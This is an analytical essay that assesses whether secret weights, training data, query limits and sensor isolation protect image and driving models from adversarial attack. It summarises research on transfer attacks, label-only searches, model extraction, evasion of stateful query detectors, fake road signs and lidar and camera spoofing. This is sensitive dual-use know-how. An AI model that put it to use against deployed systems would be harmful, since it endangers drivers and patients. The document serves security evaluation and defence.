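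Developers with few images of their own can often improve accuracy by starting from a public model, such as one trained on ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues tested how this affects the protection that secret training data provides, training targets on about 3,900 eye photographs and surrogates on 39,000 others. When the models started from random weights, the attack only lowered the target's AUC from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model with an AUC of 0.61 is of little use to a doctor. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the target's AUC to 0.88. An attack from a surrogate with the same starting point then cut it to 0.13, or to 0.45 if the surrogate had a different architecture.

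In the linear example, using a public model enlarges the part that target and surrogate share. A maker with little private data therefore gains the most from a public model, but using one gives up most of the protection that the private data offered. The size of the effect varies by task. In the same test, the attack lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.58 on chest X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 on lymph-node slides, where starting from ImageNet had not improved accuracy.

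The attacker also has to choose a similar starting point for the surrogate model. When Bortsova and colleagues attacked an eye model pretrained on ImageNet, using a surrogate trained from scratch on the same photographs, the eye model's AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.80. Hiding the starting point might therefore help, but ImageNet is such a common choice that an attacker would probably try it first.

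Image generators can now supply training data for many everyday classes. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a public generator for pictures of each class by name and trained a surrogate on the results, using no real images and no queries to the target. The surrogate correctly classified 80.6% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, compared with 93% for the target. On a similar set with 100 classes, the surrogate reached only 45.5%.

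Their attacks then succeeded between 64% and 71% of the time on CIFAR-10, but by then they had sent the target up to 150,000 queries to refine the surrogate. This shows that an attacker can get a usable classifier without any real data, but not how well an attack from it would transfer without queries. A generator also needs to have been trained on images of the subject. Its training data includes many images of cats and lorries, but perhaps very few from an infrared camera on an aircraft's nose.

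In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on paintings, comics or chest X-rays to produce harmful changes to images, then applied it to ordinary photographs. They report success rates of up to about 99%. However, the surrogate models behind those rates were trained on ImageNet, like the targets, so the rates don't show that the attack works without the target's training data.

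Attacks built with a surrogate trained to diagnose pneumonia changed the targets' answers 21% to 48% of the time, using perturbations of size 10/255. Random noise of the same size changed them 17% to 24% of the time. When the practice images were also X-rays, the attack's success rate was only about four percentage points higher than that of noise on two of the three targets. Secrecy would work quite well against an attacker who had nothing closer to the targets' task than pneumonia data.

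A model's answers can also reveal something about its training data. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that sends generated images to the target model and uses its answers to work out which of them resemble the secret data. The attack relies on generators having learned from such large collections that their output very likely covers whatever a target for a similar task was trained on. The match is imperfect because generated images tend to show their subject more distinctly than real ones.

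This recovers the general character of the training set, not the actual images. As in the linear example, that is enough to learn s but not e₁. Recovery also requires queries, and an attacker who can send many has more direct ways to attack the model. Leakage therefore matters most when the images themselves are confidential, such as patients' scans.

### Road signs and rare sensors

Keeping the training data secret helps least for a task like reading road signs. The signs look much the same throughout a country, and anyone with a camera in a car can photograph thousands of them and label them correctly. A manufacturer's private dataset might still contain quirks that an attacker can't copy, but the attacker would have nearly all the other information in it.

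Medical images are only partly secret. Patients' records are confidential, but the public collections that Bortsova and colleagues used contain 88,702 eye photographs and 112,120 chest X-rays. They also cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on unprotected servers in 67 countries. They expect many attackers to be insiders, such as clinics or insurers that could profit from a false diagnosis. A clinic has its own scans, perhaps from the same type of machine that produced the training images.

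Bortsova and colleagues still advise makers of safety-critical systems to say little about their training data, including which public datasets they used, and to rely less on public data and pretrained models. They recommend this only alongside explicit defences, and only if it doesn't noticeably reduce the system's performance. They advise keeping the test data and methods open, since hiding them makes it harder to ensure a system is safe.

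Secrecy helps most when the task and sensor are unusual and there is no suitable public model to start from. Few outsiders could repeat the hundreds of flights on which Airbus collected its video. But an attacker could generate images in a flight simulator, as Julian and colleagues did for their taxiing network, and would get the correct position with every image. None of these studies tested how well an attack computed on simulated runways would work against a model trained on real ones.

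Even a rare sensor gives less protection if the attacker has bought the product, as Valentin assumes, because the product includes the sensor. The attacker can then use it to record as many images as they like. They would still lack the correct answers for those images, but the device produces its own estimate for each one, and a surrogate trained to copy those estimates would also learn some of the target's quirks.

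## Limiting the queries an attacker can make

An attacker who has neither the weights nor a good surrogate can still send inputs to the target model and learn from its answers. Valentin's fourth assumption is that the maker can deny, limit or notice these queries. The operator of an online service can do all three to some extent, although the newest attacks often succeed before a limit or an alarm takes effect. The maker of a product that anyone can buy can do very little, because it never sees the attacker's queries.

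### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the model returns a number, such as an offset in metres or a probability, an attacker can estimate the gradient from small test changes. Write f(x) for the model's output on an image x. Write u for a direction, meaning a list of how much to change each pixel value, scaled to length 1. By moving the image a small distance σ in that direction, an attacker learns how steeply the output rises or falls:

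slope along u ≈ (f(x + σu) − f(x)) / σ.

If u changes only one pixel value, the slope is one entry of the gradient. Testing the landing model's pixel values one at a time takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original image. At 30 images a second, this takes 84 minutes.

An attacker needs fewer queries with random directions that change every pixel value at once. The attacker measures the slope along q such directions, all at right angles to each other, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. For an image with d values, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is typically √(q/d), which is 0.036 with 200 directions. By the formula of Demontis and colleagues, a small step along the estimate then does 3.6% of the damage of an equally long step along the true gradient. This is still 14 times the damage of a step in one random direction.

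An attacker with a surrogate can avoid most of these queries. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's, testing that one direction is as useful as testing about 6,000 random ones. The attacker can also use the target's answers to judge how far to trust the surrogate, because a slope near zero along the surrogate's gradient shows that it is a poor guide to the target's gradient.

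Attackers often need only a rough estimate of the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that an attacker who knows only the signs of the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries can succeed more than 70% of the time on standard image sets.

### Searching with labels alone

When a model returns only a label, such as "speed limit 50", its output changes only at the decision boundary between one label and another. Attackers who see only labels therefore look for a point on that boundary close to the original image.

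*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the labels a model returns. The attacker picks a direction and measures how far the image must move along it before the label changes. Each query halves the range of possible distances, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can use it like a score and look for directions that make it shorter.

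Measuring the distance again for every trial direction would take too many queries. The attacker can instead tilt the direction slightly and test one image at the old distance. The boundary is farther away in the new direction if the label is still correct, and closer if it is wrong. The attacker learns only the sign of the slope, but needs just one query.

Surrogates can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, if they resemble the target. Ma and colleagues attacked a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, and recorded the average length of the change needed to alter the label it gave an image. After 10,000 queries, this was 9.9 without a surrogate and 9.6 with one surrogate of an older and very different design. With five surrogates, four of them closer to the target's design, it was 2.6. With these five, the attack achieved in 2,000 queries roughly what it achieved in 8,000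 without surrogates.

### How few queries are enough

The newest label-only attacks need far fewer queries than that. Liu and colleagues start their search from a pattern based on the image's own mix of fine and coarse detail, instead of the random noise or uniform change used in earlier attacks. Creating this pattern requires no queries. They allowed changes of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels, and counted any wrong label as a success. The table shows success rates for 200 images per test. They tested ResNet-50, an ordinary network, on ImageNet photographs. They tested CLIP, a much larger model trained on pictures and text, on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

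| Queries allowed | ResNet-50, new attack | ResNet-50, best earlier attack | CLIP, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 66% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 500 | 92% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99% | 88.5% |

A version of the attack with a setting chosen in advance fooled ResNet-50 within ten queries 37% of the time. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's. With the same limit on changes, they succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, and successful attacks took about 20 queries on average.

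The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how visible the change to the image may be. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, attacked a different CLIP model with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Without surrogates, they succeeded 16.2% of the time within 2,000 queries and 30.7% within 10,000. With two surrogates, the rates were 48.7% and 78.8%. These results look much less alarming than those of Liu and colleagues, but they were obtained under a tighter limit on the total size of the change, equivalent to about eight brightness levels per pixel value.

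Adversarial training also makes the search harder. Within 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet network about half the time and one for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 about a fifth of the time. These networks had a different design from ResNet-50, so the training may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

All these targets classify images. A landing aid that reports its offset in metres reveals more information per query, but an attacker has to cause a large error in that number, which may be harder than changing a label.

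### Recovering the model from its answers

An attacker can also use queries for model extraction, which means recovering the weights or a close copy of the model's behaviour. With a simple model this takes very little work. A logistic model multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the result into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

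The attacker can undo the last step by computing ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Three queries are then enough:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | about 2 | w₁ is about 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | about −1 | w₂ is about −1 |

A logistic model with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

A deep network has no single formula that an attacker can undo in this way, but the attacker can work out its weights from the places where its slope changes. Take a network with one unit, whose output is 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). Where 2x₁ is smaller than x₂, the output is flat. Where 2x₁ is larger, the output has a slope of 6 in x₁ and −3 in x₂, so the attacker can tell from the change in slope that the unit's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are (2, −1) with the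 result multiplied by 3, or (6, −3) with the result multiplied by 1, but this doesn't matter because both versions give the same outputs.

The number of queries grows quickly with the number of units. Suppose the first layer of a network for the landing model's images had 1,000 units, each connected to the whole image. Measuring the slopes on both sides of every bend, one pixel value at a time, would take about 300 million queries. Most image networks reuse small filters, which reduces the number of queries, but deeper layers are harder because the attacker can reach them only through the layers in front. The attacker also needs outputs with many decimal places, since rounding can hide a slight bend.

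Most attackers need only a model that behaves like the target, which they can get by training a surrogate on the target's answers. Shi and colleagues used up to 150,000 queries to refine their surrogate, on images of only 32×32 pixels. To use fewer queries, an attacker can alter earlier inputs to make them harder for the surrogate. The operator can look for the many similar inputs this produces. According to Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a monitor called SEAT can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

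Copying a model takes far more queries than fooling it once, but the attacker can then use the copy to prepare attacks on any number of images without querying the original again. This suits an attack on a moving vehicle, whose camera captures a new scene every second.

### Accounts, limits and prices

The simplest restriction is to make users identify themselves and cap each account's queries. A cap of 100 queries would have stopped most of the methods that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey. It would not stop Liu and colleagues' attack, which fooled ResNet-50 two thirds of the time within 100 queries. OWASP's example limit of one query a minute would delay a 20-query attack by 20 minutes. A cap below 20 queries would shut out almost every customer with real work to do, such as a clinic with a day's scans to check.

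An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. Identity checks make this harder, but they take up honest users' time and reduce their privacy, and they do not stop someone who uses stolen accounts or works for a customer. Price does not deter many people either. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) put the usual charge for online models at $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries.

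### Rounded, hidden and noisy answers

Operators can also make each answer less informative. If the logistic model rounds its outputs to one decimal, the three answers become 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, and the attacker estimates the weights as 2.2 and −0.85. These estimates are slightly wrong in size but have the correct signs, which are all the fast gradient sign method uses.

If the model returns only a label, the attacker can still find the line where the label changes. This line reveals the ratio of the weights, 2 to −1, but not their size. The ratio is again enough to choose the direction of an attack. Hiding scores defeats attacks that depend on them, but the label-only results show that attackers now lose little without scores.

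The loss to legitimate users can be greater. Doctors lose the confidence scores they may need, and a steering controller works less well with "left" or "right" than with an offset in metres. Rounding the offset to 0.1 m might be acceptable, but an attacker can treat each rounded value as a label and search for the input at which the output changes from 1.2 to 1.3.

Adding random noise to the answers has a similar weakness, because an attacker can average it out. Suppose a landing aid adds a typical error of 0.1 m to each estimate, and the attacker wants to measure a shift of 0.01 m. The average of n answers has an error √n times smaller, so about 100 answers bring the noise down to the size of the shift. With noise of 1 m, the attacker would need 10,000 answers, but the noise alone would use up most of the 1.5 m that Boeing allowed its taxiing aircraft. The maker could add identical noise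 for identical images, so that repeating a query gains nothing, but the attacker could then average over slightly different images.

### Watching for the search itself

With stateful detection, the operator leaves the model's answers unchanged but records queries and flags sequences that look like the search for an adversarial example. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed this in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* because an attacker has to send many variations of one image, whereas most customers send unrelated ones.

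Their detector uses a separate neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists even if one is shifted or rotated. It compares each new query with the most similar earlier ones from the same account. If the new query's average distance from them is too small, the operator closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which one triggered the detector. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it. The detector still worked when they disguised attack queries with transformations.

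Later defences compared queries across all accounts. Blacklight, for example, stores coded fragments of every submitted image and rejects any query that shares too many fragments with an earlier query. Its designers reported that no attack succeeded, even when attackers disguised their queries.

Feng and colleagues then tested four such defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector, with attacks that adapt to the defence. For each defence, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Ordinary attacks were enough to beat the 2019 detector if the attacker opened a new account after each ban, which took between 2 and 21 accounts. The extra queries needed to get past the defences cost the attacker no more than about $18 per image.

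Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold. This increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, but every adaptive attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues have since adapted their own attack to Blacklight. It succeeded 43% of the time within 100 queries, and Blacklight detected none of the attempts.

### The trade-off with false alarms

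Hooda and colleagues proved that a defence based on similarity has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. Let δ be the random change that the attacker makes between two queries, and M the average distance between two ordinary images. Let K, which is at least 1, measure how unevenly the defence's similarity measure stretches distances. Then

detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ K · M / (1 − false-alarm rate).

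Reducing false alarms lowers the highest possible detection rate. The attacker can also lower it by spreading the queries farther apart. In experiments with Blacklight and a similar defence called PIHA, Hooda and colleagues found that catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary images.

For a service that receives unrelated photographs, the proof allows for good detection. If two such photographs typically differ by 0.3 per pixel value, M is about 116 for the landing model's image size. Attack queries that differ by 0.05 per pixel value are only about 19 apart, so under the formula a detector could catch nearly all of them. The failures that Feng and colleagues found must therefore have other causes, such as the way these defences measure similarity.

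The limit matters much more for a camera on a vehicle. Successive images from a slow-moving car or a taxiing aircraft are almost the same, so M may be smaller than the distance between attack queries. A detector that relies on similarity must then flag ordinary driving or miss attacks. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) gave Blacklight 100 harmless sequences of camera stills. It flagged all 100 with its settings for small images and 96 with its settings for ImageNet.

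### Newer detectors

Lee and colleagues try to avoid such false alarms by adding a second test. Their detector first collects similar queries, then examines the model's scores in the order the queries arrived. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores follow a trend. They expect the scores for harmless images to vary without a trend.

With both tests, the detector caught every attack query on average, with false-alarm rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Blacklight caught 97% and 91% of attack queries but had false-alarm rates of 31% and 42%. The new detector also flagged none of the 100 harmless camera sequences.

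That result may not hold for a moving vehicle. If an aircraft drifts to the left for three seconds, a camera running at 30 images a second produces 90 similar images, and the estimated offset rises steadily through them. The second test looks for this trend, so it could report an attack when there is none.

The detector can also be too slow. It needs at least 15 similar queries before it applies the second test, and on average it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early enough to catch the older attacks in the experiment, some of which need more than 20,000 queries, but too late for many of Liu and colleagues' attacks, which fooled ResNet-50 within ten queries in more than a third of cases.

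Lee and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks of the kind that had defeated earlier defences. Neither succeeded within 50,000 queries on any of the 20 images from each dataset. Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to change the queries so much to avoid detection that the model's answers would no longer help, though they accept that an attack with more queries might succeed. But in their tests the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had used them successfully 82% and 98% of the time. Lee and colleagues may therefore have used weaker versions of the attacks, and their defence needs to be tested against stronger ones before anyone relies on it.

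A different approach is to examine how all the queries relate to each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, link each new query to the most similar earlier ones and look for the branching pattern that an attack leaves. They report a false-alarm rate of 0.04% and a success rate for adaptive attacks of 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. They assume the attacker sees only the target's answers, which rules out help from a surrogate. An attack that needs only ten queries would also leave much less of a pattern.

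Stateful detection is still worth using for an online service. It forces attackers to use newer methods, more queries or more accounts, and the operator can investigate the query sequences it flags. A service that combines it with a hardened model is much better protected than one that uses only one of them, because hardening also forces attackers to make more queries, which makes an attack more likely to be detected.

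### A model on a server and a model in a product

All these measures work only if the operator can see the queries. Chen and colleagues point out that their detector can't detect transfer attacks and doesn't help against an attacker who has the model and can run it offline. Someone who buys a product containing the model is in almost the same position, even if the weights stay hidden. They can disconnect it from the network and show its camera as many images as they like, without an account, a fee per query or a log that the maker can read.

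A camera system that processes 30 images a second can answer 150,000 queries, as many as Shi and colleagues used, in 83 minutes. The 300 million queries in the extraction example would take less than four months, and an attacker with several units could split the queries among them. Showing pictures to a real camera adds noise, so some queries would need repeating. An attacker wouldn't face this noise with a diagnostic program that runs on a hospital's own computer and accepts image files.

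The maker still controls what the product reveals. A car might show the driver only the speed limit it has read and keep the precise scores inside its computer. The attacker still gets the labels, which are enough for the attacks of Liu and colleagues, and can learn more from how the car steers and brakes.

At 30 images a second, a detector built into the product would raise about 43 false alarms an hour, even with the 0.04% false-alarm rate reported by Li and colleagues. The similarity of successive images would probably increase that number. Switching off driver assistance at each alarm would create another hazard. If the detector only recorded its alarms, the attacker could keep the unit offline so that the record never reached the maker.

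An attacker with this freedom could search for inputs that mislead the model, as Wang and Liu (2025) show in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*. They trained a version of Meta's language model Llama 2 to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds and whether it will change lanes, then attacked it using only its answers. The attack tries many values for one piece of information about the surrounding vehicles, such as their sideways speed, and keeps those that mislead the model most. On recordings of motorway traffic, it increased the error in predicted positions by 29% and reduced the F1 score for lane changes, which accounts for both missed and false predictions, by 12%.

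This search would be hard to carry out on a car in traffic, because the scene changes within seconds and the attacker would have to keep feeding the car altered data. But an attacker who owned a second car running the same model could replay recorded scenes to it at home and learn which alterations mislead the model most often. The attacker might still have to guess the best alteration for a new scene, but could do so without querying the target car.

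## Attacks through the scene and the sensors

An attacker who has found an input that misleads a model still has to get it in front of the target's sensors. Valentin's fifth assumption is that this is hard, because nobody can reach the sensors and changing the scene achieves little. Tests on production cars partly support the claim about the scene, since most published attacks failed to hide road signs from the cars. But fooling a car with a fake sign is much easier than hiding a real one. Hiding the weights also doesn't help against an attacker who blurs a camera or sends false signals to a sensor, because neither attack requires knowledge of the model.

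### Altered signs and production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks could hide road signs from cars on sale in the United States. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from best-selling brands. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't reveal which four they used. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits and one recognises both, so there were five functions to attack.

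The researchers did not have the weights of the cars' models. They computed stickers on two public models, using three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that had already transferred between models in other people's tests. They put the stickers on signs on the roof of a car park and drove each car past at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit while passing its sign.

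Of the 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, one using RP2 and one using SIB, hid the stop sign from the same car every time. Neither attack worked against that car's speed limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Published success rates predicted these results poorly. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, yet it succeeded against one car in all three runs. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time but failed against every car. A carmaker therefore has to test its own product to find out whether it is vulnerable.

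Three runs per combination are enough to find an attack that always works, but not to rule out one that works occasionally. An attack that succeeded one time in five would still fail three times in a row about half the time. The low speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before a sign, and a camera recording 20 images a second takes about 450 pictures of it. At 30 mph the camera would take about 75.

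Secret weights cannot explain the whole drop from 51.6% to 6.67%, because the original papers also tested attacks on models whose weights the attacker had not used. The cars' unknown designs and training data may explain part of it. Poor copies of the attacks are a less likely explanation, because although Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks from the published descriptions, their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original test models.

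### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

Another possible reason is that most of the cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded correctly after 60 seconds. Software that tracks objects from image to image usually discards them within three seconds, so these cars seem to store a sign with its position and delete it only after passing that point.

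A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once. To hide the sign, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To create a fake sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose there are m such moments. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the chances that hiding works at each one, and a₁, a₂ and so on the chances that the car accepts a fake. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

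hiding: h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

fake sign: 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ).

With 20 moments, a sticker that has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of hiding it at all 20. A fake that the car has only a 10% chance of accepting at each moment has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of being accepted at least once. To have a 90% chance of hiding a sign at all 20 moments, the attacker would need a sticker that works 99.5% of the time at each moment.

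Successive images are similar, so a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next, which means real moments are not independent. If each attack either succeeded at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, hiding would work 90% of the time and the fake 10%. The true figures lie between these and the figures for independent moments.

The one car without memory also resisted every attack, so memory does not fully explain the resistance either. Wang and colleagues could not inspect that car's software to find out why it resisted.

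To see how much memory matters when the attacker has the weights, they photographed printed stop signs outdoors at distances of up to 30 m and ran public models on the images. They then used their formula to calculate how often each attack would hide the sign from a car with memory, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph:

| Attack | Images fooled, with weights | Whole approach, with weights | Images fooled, by transfer | Whole approach, by transfer |
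|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the three attacks almost always failed over a car's whole approach to the sign, even when the attacker had the model's weights. RP2 fooled its target in nearly every image taken from more than 20 m away, but in only 10% of those taken between 5 and 10 m. A car with memory would recognise the sign at that range. Having the weights helped SIB a great deal. For RP2 and FTE, the results with and without the weights are not directly comparable, because each figure with the weights comes from a single target model, while each figure without them (a transfer attack) is an average over six others. This difference is the only reason the two attacks appear to do better without the weights.

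These numbers probably understate the danger to a car that brakes for stop signs by itself. At 30 mph, a car needs about 11 m to stop even under hard braking. If it first recognises the sign at 10 m, the formula counts the attack as a failure, although the car can no longer stop in time.

Fake signs succeeded far more often. Using SIB's method for creating them, Wang and colleagues calculated a success rate of 87.6% with access to the model's weights and 64.2% when the attack was developed on another model and transferred. Keeping the weights secret therefore left most of the attack's effect in place. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, which uses an image generator to design patterns that a model recognizes as a sign but that look harmless to people. It succeeded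 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels. A car that detects a stop sign where there is none may brake suddenly in traffic. But the tests on the four production cars covered only attacks that hide signs, so they don't show how easily those cars would mistake a fake sign for a real one.

### A screen that steers the car behind it

A sign affects a car at one point on its journey, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tried to control a car over a whole route. Their attacker drives a vehicle with a screen on its back about 12 m ahead of the victim. The screen shows precomputed patterns, each meant to make the victim's model steer hard left, slightly left, straight on, slightly right or hard right.

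They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on two models that turn camera images into a planned path: SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, and TCP, a smaller network. When the attacker could use the weights to compute the patterns, they led each model to a chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. On most of these, the car drove smoothly, so a passenger might not notice anything wrong.

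The attacker watches the victim through a rear-facing camera. If the victim turns too little, the screen switches to a pattern for a sharper turn. The attacker can therefore correct a failure a moment later, whereas a sticker that fails in a few images may let the car recognise the sign. The attacker can also see from the victim's movements how the car's model is responding, and a maker cannot withhold those movements as an online service can withhold its scores.

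Sun and colleagues also tested patterns computed without the victim's own weights. On four routes, they used patterns made for one version of TCP against two others. One version followed the attacker's route to the end every time. The other, which had received further training, covered 79% to 100% of the distance.

The three versions were closely related. All used the same image network design, ResNet-34, but they differed in their later layers and training. Sun and colleagues reasonably compare the test to attacking a car after a software update. The result suggests that a maker whose weights have leaked may gain little by releasing a new version of the same model. It does not show that patterns made for one company's model would steer another's, because Sun and colleagues report no test of patterns made for TCP on SimLingo, or the reverse.

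On one route, the attacker kept full control in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light, but lost it in heavy rain and when a low sun reflected off the vehicle. A filter that smooths out suspicious patches reduced complete successes from 13 of 14 routes to 9, although in four of the five failed attacks the victim still followed the attacker for 98% or 99% of the route.

The only physical test used toy cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The left-turn pattern moved the steering by about 20° on average when the car should have driven straight. Nobody has reported doing this to a full-size car on a road, where the screen would have to outshine daylight and the targeted car might have other sensors whose readings conflict with its camera's.

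### Interference that needs no knowledge of the model

An attacker who only wants the system to fail doesn't need a computed pattern. They can put a bag over a stop sign or mud on a camera. A record of previously detected signs doesn't help if the car never detected the covered one, though a map that lists stop signs would help. Covering a sign is crude, and people can see that something is wrong, but it works equally well against every model, whether the model is secret or public.

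Sound from outside a camera can blur its picture. Many cameras contain tiny motion sensors to compensate for shaking. Sound of a suitable pitch makes these sensors vibrate and register movement that isn't there, and the camera blurs the image by correcting for it. Electromagnetic signals can also disturb the camera's circuits. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes earlier work in which attackers controlled individual pixels of one common kind of image sensor, the CCD. With another kind, CMOS, interference can change the apparent colour of a traffic light.

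*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured how such disturbances affect a whole drive. The researchers tested two models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1.1 km route in CARLA. The attacker could neither query the models nor see their weights. The researchers simulated the effect of sound by blurring the camera images and the effect of electromagnetic signals by adding coloured stripes.

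The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, so a car that finishes the route after two such collisions gets 36. The models process 20 images a second, and the attacker disturbed all of them, every fourth or every eleventh:

| Disturbance | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
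| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur, every image | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur, every 4th image | 18 | 26.13 |
| Blur, every 11th image | 36 | 70 |
| Severe stripes, every image | 0.26 | 60 |
| Severe stripes, every 4th image | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe stripes, every 11th image | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur ruined both models' driving. Transfuser still covered 65% of the route, but it committed so many offences that its score fell almost to zero. Interfuser covered only 9%. Interfuser has a built-in safety controller, which may be why its driving usually suffered less than Transfuser's. The controller also made it so cautious that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

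The results for stripes are too uneven to support firm conclusions. Transfuser drove perfectly with severe stripes in every fourth image but badly with stripes in every eleventh, and Interfuser did better with some stripes than with none. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes happen to cover something important, such as a pedestrian. With only one route, a single collision can change a score by 40%, so the large effect of continuous blur is much better supported than any of the smaller differences.

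They also tested a digital attack that adds ghost objects to the images by changing pixel brightness by at most 4 or 8 levels. It cut Transfuser's score to between 1 and 60, and Interfuser's to between 35 and 70. On a real car, an attacker would have to alter the pixels after the camera recorded them, so this attack belongs with attacks on the hardware.

Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and an attacker can fire pulses that the sensor mistakes for reflections. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used these false returns to mislead real ground vehicles about their own position. The error exceeded 4.2 m with all three common positioning methods tested, which is more than the width of a typical lane and nearly three times the 1.5 m that Boeing allowed its taxiing aircraft. These methods match each scan against a map or earlier scans, so the attacker exploits the geometry of the place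 and does not need the weights of any neural network.

False returns often failed in places with many distinctive features, because the vehicle could still locate itself from the genuine reflections. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made false returns work much more often in cities and indoors by changing their shape and timing as the vehicle moved.

An attacker can deceive a lidar with an ordinary flat mirror, without electronics or any information about the software. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams, which added an obstacle that wasn't there or hid a real one, depending on the mirror's angle. The paper confirmed the effect in physical experiments and showed that it led Autoware, an open-source driving system, into dangerous manoeuvres.

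These attacks are harder to carry out on a moving vehicle than the results may suggest. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and examines what each attack would need in practice. Sound and electromagnetic attacks need a source that is close to the sensor and precisely aimed, and they depend on how the maker has mounted and shielded the sensor. With modern lidar, attackers still struggle to place a false object within 5 m of the vehicle, where it would trigger an emergency stop. However, a false object that starts farther away and appears to approach may make the vehicle brake hard, because the software predicts a collision. These obstacles to an attack are physical, so they would remain even if the maker published the model.

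### What it means to restrict access to a sensor

Valentin's condition is that an adversary's physical access to the sensor and computing devices "must be prevented". A maker can prevent physical access in the ordinary sense by locking the housing, protecting the cables and checking that the camera is the original. These measures stop an attacker who wants to replace the camera or alter its images on the way to the computer.

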